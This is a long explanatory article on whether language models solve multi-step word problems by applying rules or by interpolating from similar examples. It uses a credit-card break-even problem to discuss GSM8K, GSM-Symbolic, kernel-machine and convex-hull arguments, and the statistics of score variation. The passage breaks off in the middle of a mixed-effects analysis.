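# How language models solve multi-step word problems: by applying rules or by interpolating from similar examples

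## The credit-card problem and what is being asked about it

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers make one by adjusting a very large network of numerical settings until its predictions fit an enormous collection of existing writing. Language models can solve word problems, which describe a situation in ordinary language and leave the reader to work out a quantity. Present-day models get most school-level word problems right, but researchers disagree about how they do it. A model might derive the answer from general relations between the quantities, as a pupil does after learning some algebra, or it might put the answer together from similar problems in its training text.

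Applying rules and interpolating from similar examples both sound like plausible ways for a language model to solve the following problem. Card A pays 1% cash back and has no annual fee. Card B pays 3% cash back and costs $96 a year. How much does a person have to spend in a year before Card B becomes the better choice?

### The algebra, and a second question that looks like the first

Call the yearly spending S. Card A returns 0.01S. Card B returns 0.03S, from which the holder has to take off the $96 fee. The two cards leave the holder equally well off when

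0.01S = 0.03S − 96

Subtracting 0.01S from both sides and adding 96 gives 96 = 0.02S, so

S = 96 / 0.02 = 4,800

At $4,800 a year, Card A pays $48, and Card B pays $144 minus the $96 fee, which is also $48. This makes $4,800 the break-even spending, the yearly amount at which two cards leave the holder equally well off. A person who spends $3,600 does better with Card A ($36 against $12), and one who spends $6,000 does better with Card B ($84 against $60).

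The same steps work for any pair of cards. Doctor of Credit's *Determining Whether Your Rewards Spending Outweighs an Annual Fee*, a post on a personal-finance blog, works through them with letters in place of numbers and shows that the break-even spending is the extra fee divided by the extra cash-back rate. The post applies this formula to a warehouse-club membership that costs $55 more than the basic one and returns 2% on purchases, which breaks even at $2,750. The formula also covers cards that no one has issued yet, and people have this generality in mind when they ask whether a model applies a rule.

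If the person has no other card and would otherwise pay cash, Card B's rewards only have to cover its fee, so 0.03S = 96 and S = $3,200. This comparison is also reasonable, and published advice often uses it. In Experian's *Is It Worth Paying an Annual Fee for a Credit Card?*, a card with a $100 fee and 2% cash back breaks even at $5,000. WalletHub, a personal-finance company, puts the break-even point for a card with a $95 fee and a 1.5% rate at just over $6,333, and adds that beating the best no-fee cards takes more spending.

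Whether a credit card's annual fee is worth paying can depend on what the card is compared with. *When Is a Credit Card Annual Fee Worth It?* (Rose and Jarvis, 2026) describes a shopper who spends $400 a month on groceries with a 3% card. The card returns $144 over the year, and after a $110 fee the shopper is $34 ahead. That is correct if the alternative is no card, but a card with no fee that pays 1% would have returned $48 on the same groceries, leaving the shopper $14 better off than with the 3% card.

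So a model that answers "$3,200" to the two-card question has used a valid formula and calculated correctly, but the formula answers a different question. Worked examples of both kinds appear on the web, and web text makes up much of language models' training data.

### The parts of the task

To solve the problem, the solver has to find two rates and two fees in the text, including a fee of zero that appears only as the words "no annual fee". Each number then has to be matched to the right card, which researchers call binding. Swapping the two rates gives the equation 0.03S = 0.01S − 96, whose solution is an impossible spending total of −$4,800. The solver also has to choose the right relation, which is that the difference between the rates must earn back the fee. Dividing the $96 fee by that difference gives $4,800, while dividing it by the 3% rate alone gives $3,200, which is wrong. The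 arithmetic is only one subtraction and one division, but a misplaced decimal point turns $4,800 into $480 or $48,000.

The equation also depends on conditions that need checking, most of them unstated. It assumes that Card B pays 3% on every purchase, but real cards often don't pay one rate on everything. Experian lists an American Express card that earns four points per dollar at restaurants on up to $50,000 of spending a year, and one point after that. Doctor of Credit warns that breaking even may be impossible if the higher rate stops before the break-even spending is reached. The equation also leaves out interest, so it misleads anyone who carries a balance from month to month.

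Models get some of these parts wrong more often than others. For *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026), Hiray, Shah and colleagues had finance specialists write 1,800 questions from real credit-card agreements, then tested 11 models on them, most from 2025. The best models answered about 79% correctly when the grading allowed a 5% margin, and about 72% when it allowed 0.2%. The team also labelled every kind of error in 50 wrong answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. In 35 of them, the model found the right concept but applied the wrong formula or contract rule, such as simple interest where the agreement called for compound interest. It missed a condition in 27. It made an error in arithmetic or in counting days in only seven, and misread what was being asked in four.

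Fifty errors from one model are a small sample, and Hiray and colleagues present the count as an audit of that model alone. Their questions also come with long legal documents, unlike the two-card problem. Still, the share of arithmetic errors is low compared with five years earlier, when Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, found calculation errors so common in OpenAI's models that they trained the models to use a calculator.

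Unstated conditions also cause problems outside finance. Suppose someone wants to wash their car and asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash a short distance away. The only useful answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, studied this puzzle in six models and estimated that the distance influenced the reply between 8.7 and 38 times as much as the goal did. People usually walk short distances, and the models followed that pattern even where it didn't make sense.

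People make mistakes at the same steps, including people who write test questions. The public data from the credit-card study, *CreditQA*, include a question about how many weeks it takes for cash-machine fees to reach $100 if a customer withdraws $300 today and again every 15 days. Each withdrawal costs $12, so the ninth takes the total past $100, and the answer key gives nine weeks. But the ninth withdrawal comes 120 days after the first, or about 17 weeks. Whoever wrote the key divided correctly and then counted withdrawals as weeks. A few errors like this in an answer key are a reason not to trust any score to within a percentage point.

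A model need not solve every part of the problem in the same way. It could choose the division 96 / 0.02 only because the wording resembles other fee problems, then carry it out by a procedure that works for any two numbers. The question of whether the model reasons or matches patterns may therefore have one answer for the choice of relation and another for the arithmetic.

### How a model arrives at an answer

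A model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, appends it and repeats. During training, developers run the network over real text, the training data, and adjust its settings so that the tokens that actually follow become more probable. For a text made of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, training pushes down the sum

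−log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) − …

in which a term is large whenever the network gave a low probability to the token that really came next. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller and more selective collection, such as maths problems with solutions.

That sum doesn't specify a method. A network can do well on it either by blending the answers to thousands of fee problems it has learned from or by performing the division. The two methods give different results on text unlike the training data, but the sum doesn't cover such text.

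Sampling is the step in which the program picks a token, and it is controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature zero the program always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding). At higher temperatures it sometimes picks less probable ones, so the same question can produce $4,800 on one run and a different answer on the next. Cobbe and colleagues used temperature zero when a model made one guess per problem and 0.7 when it made a hundred, because a hundred guesses are useful only if they differ.

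Most models do better when they write out their working, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters to write out solutions to word problems in full sentences, and it got 20.6% of them right. When they trained it to give only the answer, it got 5.2%. One reason for the gain is that each line the model writes becomes input for the next. Once it has written "96 = 0.02S", it only has to divide 96 by 0.02 to find S.

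*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) credits many of the latest advances to "thinking models", also known as reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they respond. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a checking procedure scores the attempts, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring attempts more probable. For mathematics, the score often depends on whether the final answer is right.

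### GSM8K

Much of the evidence about word problems comes from GSM8K ("Grade School Math 8K"), a collection of about 8,500 human-written problems that Cobbe and colleagues released in 2021. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every one. In a typical problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. She has 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies, or 8 × 12 = 96, so each person gets 96 ÷ 16 = 6. The writers tried to avoid problems that differ only on the surface, so that a model could not pass because it had been trained on near-copies. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact split as 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing.

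The two-card problem would sit comfortably in this collection, perhaps towards the harder end, since most GSM8K problems need no unknown S.

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their results and estimated that a model fine-tuned on the GSM8K training problems would need about 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the test problems, roughly 57,000 times as many as their largest model had. In 2023, *TinyGSM* reported that a model with 1.3 billion parameters solved 81.5%. The difference came largely from the training data. Another language model took each grade-school problem it was given and wrote ten similar ones, each with a complete computer program as its solution, and the small model trained on the results.

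### Why a correct answer does not settle it

That 81.5% is consistent with the small model applying rules or interpolating from similar examples. Training on a great many similar problems could have taught it a general method, as practice does for a pupil, or it could have supplied so many examples that every test question closely resembles one of them.

A single correct answer is even weaker evidence of how a model solved a problem. Cobbe and colleagues noticed that some solutions reached the right final number by flawed reasoning, and this could easily happen with the two-card problem. Suppose a model has seen so many examples of 2% cards that it divides any annual fee by 0.02. It will answer $4,800, which is correct only because the rates of Card A and Card B happen to differ by two percentage points. If Card A's rate were raised to 1.5%, the correct answer would be $6,400, but the model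 would still answer $4,800. Reinforcement learning that scores only final answers would have strengthened this habit whenever it produced the right one.

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal. They stress novelty because it separates reasoning from remembering a solution or imitating its steps. By that definition, the reply "$4,800" alone doesn't show whether a model reasoned. It counts as reasoning if the model has never seen such a problem, but may count as recall if the model has seen it often. Telling which requires evidence about what was in the training data, how changing the problem affects the answer, or what happens inside the network between question and reply.

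The distinction doesn't matter to someone with an ordinary pair of cards, since the answer is right either way. It matters for unfamiliar problems, because the competing accounts (general rules, blended answers, a remembered procedure with new numbers filled in, or many narrow partial rules) lead to different predictions about which ones the model will get wrong. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), concludes that significant failures persist even in seemingly simple scenarios, so how hard a problem is for a human is a poor guide to whether a model will get it wrong.

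People with unusual credit-card problems are often the ones who can least afford a wrong answer. Hiray and colleagues cite surveys in which more than half of adults already use AI tools for personal finance. In their own tests, models often made errors on problems involving late-payment penalties and very small balances, which are more likely to affect people on lower incomes. A cardholder with one of these problems who gets the answer to a more common question has little sign that it is wrong, because it reads as smoothly as a correct one.

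## Competing accounts of how the model reaches the answer

Researchers have proposed four main accounts of how a language model could reach $4,800. It could blend the answers to similar problems (answer interpolation), recall a familiar procedure and fill in the new numbers (template matching), combine the outputs of many narrow, partial rules (a bundle of heuristics), or derive the answer from general relations between the quantities (rule application). All four are consistent with a correct answer, but they predict different mistakes on other problems.

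### Answer interpolation

Suppose a model's training data contains only two fee problems. In both, one card costs $96 a year more than the other. The more expensive card's cash-back rate is 1 percentage point higher in the first problem and 3 points higher in the second, so the break-even spending is $9,600 and $3,200 a year, respectively.

The simplest way to interpolate is to draw a straight line between these two answers. Each extra point in the rate gap then lowers the answer by $3,200, so the line gives 12,800 − 3,200g for a gap of g points. The correct formula is 9,600/g.

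| Rate gap (points) | Correct break-even spending | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $19,200 | $11,200 |
| 1 (training case) | $9,600 | $9,600 |
| 2 | $4,800 | $6,400 |
| 3 (training case) | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| 4 | $2,400 | $0 |

Because 9,600/g drops steeply at first and then flattens out, a straight line through two training cases is too high between them and too low on either side. An answer of $6,400 to the two-card problem would therefore be a signature error, a wrong answer that only the interpolation account predicts.

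The interpolation account is most plausible when the model has trained on a great many similar examples. With training cases at gaps of 1.9 and 2.1 points, linear interpolation gives $4,812 at 2 points, and a model that rounds to the nearest hundred would answer correctly. Where the training data are this dense, interpolation can be as good as algebra for practical purposes. The two methods give different answers where examples are sparse, as they may well be for a half-point gap.

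The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* (Chollet and Watson, 2025) explains arithmetic as interpolation. It describes a transformer, the type of network behind present-day language models, trained on hundreds of thousands of sums such as 4357 + 8936. The network becomes very accurate but still makes occasional mistakes because, according to the book, it estimates each result by interpolating between sums in its training data. The book argues that a network is a chain of smooth transformations, which are poorly suited to step-by-step operations such as carrying a digit. It also claims that state-of-the-art language models add correctly only about 70% of the time without outside tools, but this figure adds little support because the book names no model or test for it.

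### Template matching

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning test, compared a language model to a database in his 2023 post *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*. The database holds millions of small programs as well as facts. In his account, part of a prompt is the key that selects a program, and the rest supplies the inputs. In "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", the words "rewrite" and "in the style of" are the key, while Shakespeare and the poem are the inputs.

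If the model is matching templates, the annual fee and cash-back rates in the two-card problem would trigger the program "divide the extra fee by the extra rate", with $96 and 2% as inputs. This program gives the correct answer for every row of the table. For a half-point gap, it gives 96 / 0.005 = 19,200, whether or not the model has seen such a gap before. A test that changes only the numbers therefore can't distinguish template matching from rule application.

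Template matching fails when the recalled procedure no longer fits the problem. Suppose Card B pays 3% on only the first $3,000 of yearly spending and 1% after that. Its advantage over Card A can never exceed 2% of $3,000, or $60, so the card never earns back its $96 fee. A model that recalls the usual procedure will still answer $4,800. A model could also recall the wrong procedure from the start and divide the fee by the full 3% to get $3,200.

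*Deep Learning with Python* gives an example of this kind of failure. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered that 10 kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same. Many websites carry the trick question in which both weigh one kilo, and the model gave the familiar answer, ignoring the changed weight. The book reports that developers later corrected the answer to this particular prompt.

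Other researchers have proposed versions of the same idea. According to *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2024), Yang and colleagues hold that models memorise the fixed parts of a chain of reasoning, while Dziri and colleagues hold that models match pieces of a multi-step calculation to pieces they have already seen. On Dziri and colleagues' view, a model could solve a new problem if it had seen every piece of it before, even in other combinations.

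Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, describes what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval" in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). The phrase covers both answers and procedures. A language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, mixing and matching as it goes, whereas a database returns a stored record exactly. He thinks this is why models can both produce new text and make things up.

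His group tested the idea on planning problems, including Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. GPT-4 produced correct plans for about 30% of the Blocks World problems. When the group disguised the names of the actions and objects without changing the problems' logic, GPT-4's accuracy collapsed. Ordinary planning programs still solved the disguised versions easily.

If GPT-4 had been applying the rules of the problem, the names should not have mattered so much. But GPT-4 solved 30% of the original problems, so it is not a good guide to how models solve problems they usually get right. It is also several generations old. The result also does not show whether the names helped GPT-4 recall whole plans, general procedures or something smaller.

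Kambhampati doesn't count a shortcut that gives the right answer as reasoning unless the solver can establish from first principles that it is correct. He also argues that fine-tuning a model on planning problems only turns planning into retrieval, so better scores after such training would not convince him that the model is planning. He admits that memorising is hard to tell from solving, in people as well as machines. For example, the interview question "Why are manhole covers round?" may have tested reasoning when it was new, but now it mostly tests whether a candidate has studied lists of interview questions.

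*Deep Learning with Python* says that an ordinary language model can reuse its stored programs but cannot combine them into new ones while answering. Chollet makes an exception for some newer systems, which search through many possible reasoning steps before they answer. In December 2024 one of these, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, scored 76% on the 2019 version of ARC-AGI at about $200 per puzzle, and 88% at more than $20,000 per puzzle. Models without such a search had reached about 10%. The book calls o3 the first model to show signs of genuine fluid intelligence, but also compares the result to cracking a code with a supercomputer.

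ARC-AGI consists of grid puzzles, so a high score does not show how a model solves word problems. But Chollet no longer fully supports the claim that language models can only retrieve what they have stored.

### A bundle of heuristics

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, an online essay that its author presents as speculative, proposes that networks consist of a great many heuristics, which are simple rules that each work for a limited range of inputs. Each heuristic is a small function, such as a lookup or an if-then rule, learned from the training data. Every layer contains several, and later layers use the outputs of earlier ones. The network can handle new inputs if it can combine its heuristics in ways that never occurred in training.

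In the two-card problem, one heuristic might favour answers that begin with 48 whenever 96 and 2 appear together in a division. Another might favour answers in the thousands when the problem is about yearly card spending, and a third might favour round numbers. Together they would make $4,800 the most probable answer, even though none of them is the formula.

With a gap of half a point, one heuristic in the same kind of system might correctly supply the digits 192 while another still produces answers in the low thousands, and the model would then write $1,920 instead of $19,200. Straight-line interpolation would give $11,200, which has the wrong digits. A model that relies on a bundle of heuristics should generally get one group of fees and rates right and a neighbouring group wrong, even though the second group looks no harder.

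The essay suggests that planning, and even a model of the world, could consist of heuristics, and that learning more of them might be enough to reach very capable AI, so it doesn't treat heuristics as a sign that a model is weak. This account may be too flexible. The essay concedes that a large enough bag of heuristics can reproduce any behaviour, which makes some versions of the idea impossible to refute. For example, a bag with a separate entry for every pair of fee and rate gap would give the same answers as the formula.

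The account is testable only if it limits the number of heuristics or specifies which ones the model uses. The essay proposes that people should be able to understand the heuristics that researchers find. It also warns that researchers will tend to find simple heuristics whether or not these produce most of the model's answers, because they are easier to find inside a network than complicated structures.

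### Rule application

On this account, the model works from the relations between the quantities. It represents the two returns, sets them equal or does something equivalent, and calculates the result. It may do this inside the network or in its written chain of thought. A model that applies rules can still make mistakes, just as a pupil who understands long division can.

Some evidence that networks can learn general procedures comes from modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because the count starts again at twelve. Hu and colleagues cite work by Nanda and colleagues and by Zhong and colleagues, who found small networks that represented each number as an angle and added numbers by combining the angles. Such a procedure works for every pair of numbers.

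Turning a clock hand is a smooth operation, yet it gives an exact answer to a problem about whole numbers. Smoothness alone therefore does not prevent a network from carrying out an exact procedure, so the textbook's explanation of why networks add badly is incomplete. Ordinary addition may still be harder to learn because it involves carrying digits across many places.

The networks in these studies were small and learned only one task, which limits what they show about a model trained on the whole web. Hu and colleagues also report that when they removed some examples from a similar training set, the network still did much worse on test problems than on training problems. Other work they cite shows that transformers can in principle solve linear equations when they write out intermediate steps, so suitable settings of the network exist, but training might not find them.

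The rule-based and retrieval accounts disagree most clearly about which problems should be difficult. If a model applies rules, a half-point gap should be about as easy as a two-point gap, because both need one subtraction and one division, and problems should become harder as they need more steps or longer numbers. *Deep Learning with Python* argues instead that a model's ability to solve a problem has "nothing to do with problem complexity, and everything to do with familiarity". If so, a long but common problem should be easier than a short, unusual one.

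### The kernel-machine argument

Two mathematical arguments seem to offer a way to settle the question without testing any particular model. One of them comes from Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*. Gradient descent is the standard way to train a network. It repeatedly works out which small change in the network's settings would most reduce the error on the training data, and makes that change. A kernel machine is an older and simpler kind of learning system that keeps its training examples and compares each new question with them. Its answer to a question x has the form

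y(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + b

in which x₁, x₂ and so on are the training examples, the kernel K measures how similar each one is to the question, and the a's are weights.

Domingos's proof traces how each training example affects the answer to x. When gradient descent adjusts the settings to reduce the error on x₁, the answer to x also moves. It moves a lot if the answers to x and x₁ depend on the same settings in the same way, and hardly at all if they depend on different ones. The trained network's answer to x is the untrained network's answer, b, plus the sum of these movements over all of training. K(x, x₁) measures how much the two answers depended on the same settings during training, and a₁ reflects how strongly the error on x₁ pushed on those settings.

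Domingos concludes that deep networks essentially memorise their training data and answer by similarity. A system with exactly this form can still follow a general rule, as a small example shows, so his conclusion does not prove that models interpolate instead of applying rules.

Take a model that has to learn how much more Card B returns than Card A on $4,800 of spending, before the fee. Its two training cases are a gap of 1 point, which gives $48, and a gap of 3 points, which gives $144. The model multiplies the gap by one adjustable number, which starts at zero. Gradient descent raises that number to 48, so the model's answer for any gap g becomes 48g, which is the correct rule. The same model in kernel form is

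4.8 × (1 × g) + 14.4 × (3 × g)

Each term compares the new gap with one of the training gaps by multiplying the two, then weights the product. For a gap of 2 points, the terms are 9.6 and 86.4, which add up to the correct answer, $96. For a gap of 10 points, far outside the training cases, they add up to $480, which is also correct. So the model is a weighted sum over its training examples and also applies a rule that holds everywhere. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) shows that the kernel formula is exact for all models of this linear type.

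The theorem also uses "kernel machine" loosely. In an ordinary kernel machine the weights are fixed after training, but Domingos acknowledges that in his version they change with the question. His measure of similarity also depends on the network, so two inputs that look very different can count as close if the network treats them alike. His example is the peaks of a wave, which are all close by this measure however far apart they lie. Similarly, a network might treat a credit-card problem and a warehouse-membership problem as close because both need the same division. A similarity measure that picks out problems with the same solution already does much of what people usually attribute to a rule.

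Courtois and colleagues also tested what networks learn in practice. In one task, the network was given a row of 128 cells, some of them marked as edges, and had to fill the cells between one edge and the next. A simple rule solves this task: count the edges from the left, and fill a cell when the count is odd. They designed a network that could carry out this rule and trained it on 10,000 rows with 10 edges each. On rows with 20 edges, its error was about 10⁻⁷. In their view, it had learned the correct algorithm.

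A slight change to the network's design prevented it from learning the task at all. A much larger version learned a less exact solution, with an error of about 10⁻³ on rows with 10 edges and 10⁻² on rows with 20. Another network learned to fill in two-dimensional shapes almost perfectly but failed on shapes too different from its training examples. Courtois and colleagues take such failures as support for Domingos's view that networks trained on complex tasks mostly interpolate.

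The theorem would classify all of these networks as kernel machines, so it cannot explain the contrast between them or show whether a given language model has learned a rule for break-even spending.

### The convex-hull argument

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) make the opposite mathematical argument in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They argue that successful models almost never interpolate, using a strict geometric definition. A new point counts as interpolation if it lies within the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, and as extrapolation if it lies outside.

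If the rate gap is the only property that matters, and the training cases have gaps of 1 and 3 points, the hull is the range from 1 to 3. A gap of 2 points is inside that range, and a gap of half a point is outside it. If the fee also varies, each case is a point on a plane, and the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Each further property adds a dimension, and language models represent text with thousands of numbers.

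As dimensions are added, a new point quickly becomes very unlikely to fall inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points scattered evenly through a d-dimensional ball. When d is large, a new point will probably lie outside the hull unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points, which is around 11 trillion for 100 dimensions.

They found the same pattern in real images. They took a standard image-recognition network, which describes each picture with 512 numbers, and checked how many test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. Using only 10 of the 512 numbers, they found that between 90% and 95% of test pictures fell inside, depending on the picture collection. With 30 numbers, the share fell to between 0% and 14%. They did not test language models, but the geometry is not specific to pictures. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via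 Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) makes the same general point, and adds that it holds even when new data come from the same source as the training data.

New questions almost never fall between old ones in the geometric sense, so this simple form of interpolation can't explain models' success. Balestriero and colleagues therefore conclude that whether a question lies inside or outside the convex hull of the training examples doesn't predict how well a model will perform.

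For the same reason, the result doesn't show that models apply rules. A program could store a million word problems and answer each new question by copying the answer to the closest one. With thousands of dimensions, almost every new question would lie outside the hull of the stored ones, so the program would be extrapolating by the geometric definition, even though it has no rules about fees. A point outside the hull can also be very close to it. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that test images fall outside the hull even when each is described by 64 numbers, but calls the extent of extrapolation "significant yet limited".

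Chollet also uses "interpolation" differently, to mean moving between examples along a manifold, a smooth curved surface on which the realistic examples lie. *Deep Learning with Python* distinguishes this from averaging raw data. Averaging the pixels of two handwritten digits usually gives a smudge that is not a digit, while moving along the manifold gradually turns one digit into the other, with a readable digit at every stage. The convex-hull result is about averaging raw data and does not apply to interpolation along a manifold.

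But if the network can learn which quantity to interpolate, interpolation may no longer be an alternative to the rule. The straight line in the table above joined the dollar answers. A line joining their reciprocals, 1/9,600 and 1/3,200, gives 1/4,800 for a gap of 2 points and 1/19,200 for half a point, both exactly right. This works because the reciprocal of the break-even spending is proportional to the rate gap. Whether a model answers $6,400 or $4,800 can therefore depend on which quantity it has learned to represent, and neither mathematical argument shows which one that is.

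### Rules and similarity as ends of a scale

Psychologists met a similar difficulty in working out whether people sort objects by rules or by resemblance to remembered examples. In *Similarity and Rules* (1998), Ulrike Hahn and Nick Chater argued that the difference lies in how a person matches a new case to stored knowledge. A rule is more abstract than the cases it covers and applies only when a case matches it completely. A remembered example is specific, and a new case can match it partly. For instance, the rule "Divide the extra fee by the extra rate" either fits a pair of cards or doesn't, whereas a new card offer can resemble a remembered one more or less closely.

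In *The Rules versus Similarity Distinction* (2005), Emmanuel Pothos proposed that following a rule is itself a judgement of similarity, based on only one or a few properties. He placed it at one end of a scale, with comparisons based on all properties at once at the other. On this view, a model is near the rule end if only the fees and the rates affect its answer to the two-card problem. It is closer to the similarity end the more its answer depends on the names of the cards, the wording or how familiar the numbers are.

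Reasoning by rules and reasoning by cases are two ends of a scale, but the difference between them is real, and researchers who test models need some way to draw a line. In proposing one, Hu and colleagues point out that even following rules takes memory. To add 42 and 57 digit by digit, a person has to remember that 2 + 7 = 9 and 4 + 5 = 9. Hu and colleagues call such basic pieces of knowledge unit rules. By their definition, a model reasons by rules if it needs only a finite set of unit rules that a training set of reasonable size can easily cover. If training could hardly cover them all, the model reasons by cases.

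For example, someone who knows the 100 sums of two single digits and can carry a one can add numbers of any length. Someone who learned every sum of two numbers below 100,000 separately would have to learn 10 billion sums, and still couldn't add two six-digit numbers. In the definition, whether training could cover the set therefore matters more than whether the set is finite, since 10 billion is finite too.

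By this criterion, a model that has memorised "divide the extra fee by the extra rate" reasons by rules when it solves problems about ordinary pairs of cards. It needs only that procedure and some arithmetic, and it can easily learn both in training. Template matching and rule application are therefore the same for this narrow family of problems.

The two accounts differ again once the problems include real card terms. A card may waive the fee in the first year, cap the higher rate, pay a sign-up bonus or exclude some purchases. With 20 such optional terms there are more than a million possible combinations, and a model that used a separate template for each would need more templates than it could plausibly learn in training. A model that had learned what each term does would need only about 20 rules and a way to combine them. The same stored formula can therefore count as a rule for one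 set of problems and as a memorised case for a wider set.

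## Why rewording a problem or changing its numbers can change the answer

Someone who solves the two-card problem by algebra will get it right whether the cards are named A and B or Silver and Gold, and whether the fee is $96 or $84. A model that depends on similar examples may do worse the less its problem resembles them. Researchers have therefore written variants of test problems, with new names, numbers or phrasing, and counted how many answers go wrong. A model can fail on a variant for several reasons, some of which would affect even a solver that applied rules throughout, so these errors don't by themselves rule out rule application, although early results seemed to.

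### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues released in 2024. They turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates by replacing the names and numbers with blanks and setting conditions on what could fill them. A template for the two-card problem, for example, would need a condition that Card B's rate is higher than Card A's. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 test sets of 100 problems each. Every new problem takes the same steps to solve as its original.

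GSM-Symbolic tested 25 models. Four came from OpenAI, and the rest were open models, which anyone can download, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each model first saw eight solved examples. Google's Gemma2-9B scored over 12 percentage points higher on its best set of variants than on its worst, and the gap for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini was about 15 points. Of the 25 models, 21 also scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the variants.

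The team then changed names and numbers separately. Scores varied even when only the names changed, but they varied more and fell further when the numbers changed. With only the names changed, a model's score on the original problems was usually near the middle of its scores on the variants.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were not reasoning formally. They thought the models matched each question and its solution steps to similar ones in the training data, which may have included some of the original test questions. They also cited results from GSM-NoOp, a companion test that adds irrelevant remarks to the problems and lowers scores much more than changing the numbers does.

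"Pattern matching" covers several accounts, and the results fit some better than others. Template matching works with any numbers as long as the arithmetic is right, so it alone doesn't explain why changing the numbers lowers accuracy more than changing the names. Interpolation does explain this, because new numbers can fall where training examples are sparse. A bundle of heuristics does too, since each heuristic works only for some numbers. Poor arithmetic would also explain it, whatever method the model used to choose the formula.

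Some models also showed little or no drop. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 95.0% of the original problems right and 94.9% of the variants. The reasoning model o1-mini did slightly better on the variants (94.5% against 93.0%), while the larger o1-preview fell from 96.0% to 92.7%.

### How often answers change by chance

A changed answer means little unless one knows how often the model's answer changes when the question stays the same. This rate is the repeat baseline. Suppose a model applies the right rules to every problem but slips on 1% of its steps, perhaps by miscopying a number. It solves a five-step problem only if all five steps go right, and the probability of that is

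0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951

or 95.1%. Now suppose the model attempts the identical question twice, with independent slips. The probability that one attempt is right and the other wrong is

2 × 0.951 × 0.049 ≈ 0.093

so the two attempts differ in correctness about 9.3% of the time. For a two-step problem the figure is 3.9%, and for an eight-step problem it is 14.3%. This model never does anything but apply rules, yet it looks unstable, and it looks more unstable on longer problems.

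Measuring the repeat baseline is harder than calculating it. At temperature zero, a model that gets the same question twice will usually write the same answer, mistakes included, so the baseline seems to be almost zero. But a variant is a new text, so the model can make mistakes in different places. Repeated runs at a higher temperature better show how error-prone the model is, although the higher temperature may add errors of its own.

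Chance can also account for the spreads in GSM-Symbolic. If a model has the same probability p of solving each of 100 problems, its scores on different sets will have a standard deviation (roughly, their typical distance from the average) of

√(100 × p × (1 − p))

points. Gemma2-9B averaged 79.1% on the variants, which gives 4.1 points. With 50 sets, the best and worst scores would typically be about 18 points apart. In fact the standard deviation was 2.99 points and the gap a little over 12. For Phi-3.5-mini, the formula gives a standard deviation of 3.8 points and a gap of about 17, against actual figures of 3.38 and about 15.

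Both models' scores therefore varied less than they would have if a weighted coin had decided each answer. We would expect this if some problems are easy for a model in nearly every version and others are hard in nearly every version. The scores did spread widely, but this doesn't show that new names and numbers make them vary more than chance would.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reject the comparison with a coin. They argue that a true reasoner who can solve a problem should solve it every time, even if the names in it change. Gemma2-9B didn't meet this standard. The researchers accept that people make slips too, but think these are extremely rare on grade-school problems, especially when people can write down their working.

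The disagreement over whether these models reason is partly about what "reasoning" means. If it means near-perfect reliability on easy problems, then many of these models did not reason. But we can't tell from their mistakes alone which method they used, because a model that applied rules carelessly would also make mistakes, just as a pupil doing long division might get one problem in twenty wrong.

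### A second look at the drop

The average drop from the originals to the variants is stronger evidence than the spread. Random slips should turn wrong answers into right ones about as often as the reverse, so they can't explain a drop that persists across many problems. But they can produce a drop in a small sample, and GSM-Symbolic has only 100 original problems.

Mirzadeh and colleagues first tested the drop by treating the score on the original problems as exact and checking whether the 50 variant scores differed from it, which they did for most models. But the original score comes from a single run on 100 problems, so it could easily be three or four points off, while the average of the 50 variant scores is precise to within about half a point for Gemma2-9B. Treating both as exact makes even a small difference look certain. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that Ivanova and colleagues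 objected to this test in 2025, and that the results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again and analysed the answers in a way that allows for the shared problems. Fifty versions of one problem are not 50 independent problems, because a model that finds the original hard will probably find the others hard too. Their analysis, a mixed-effects model, gives each problem its own level of difficulty:

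log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bV + u

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, V is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant, and u is the problem's difficulty. After adjusting for difficulty, b measures how much the variants change the model's chances of answering correctly. To see how much b could vary by chance, the team recalculated it 2,000 times, each time with a new random selection from the 100 problems.

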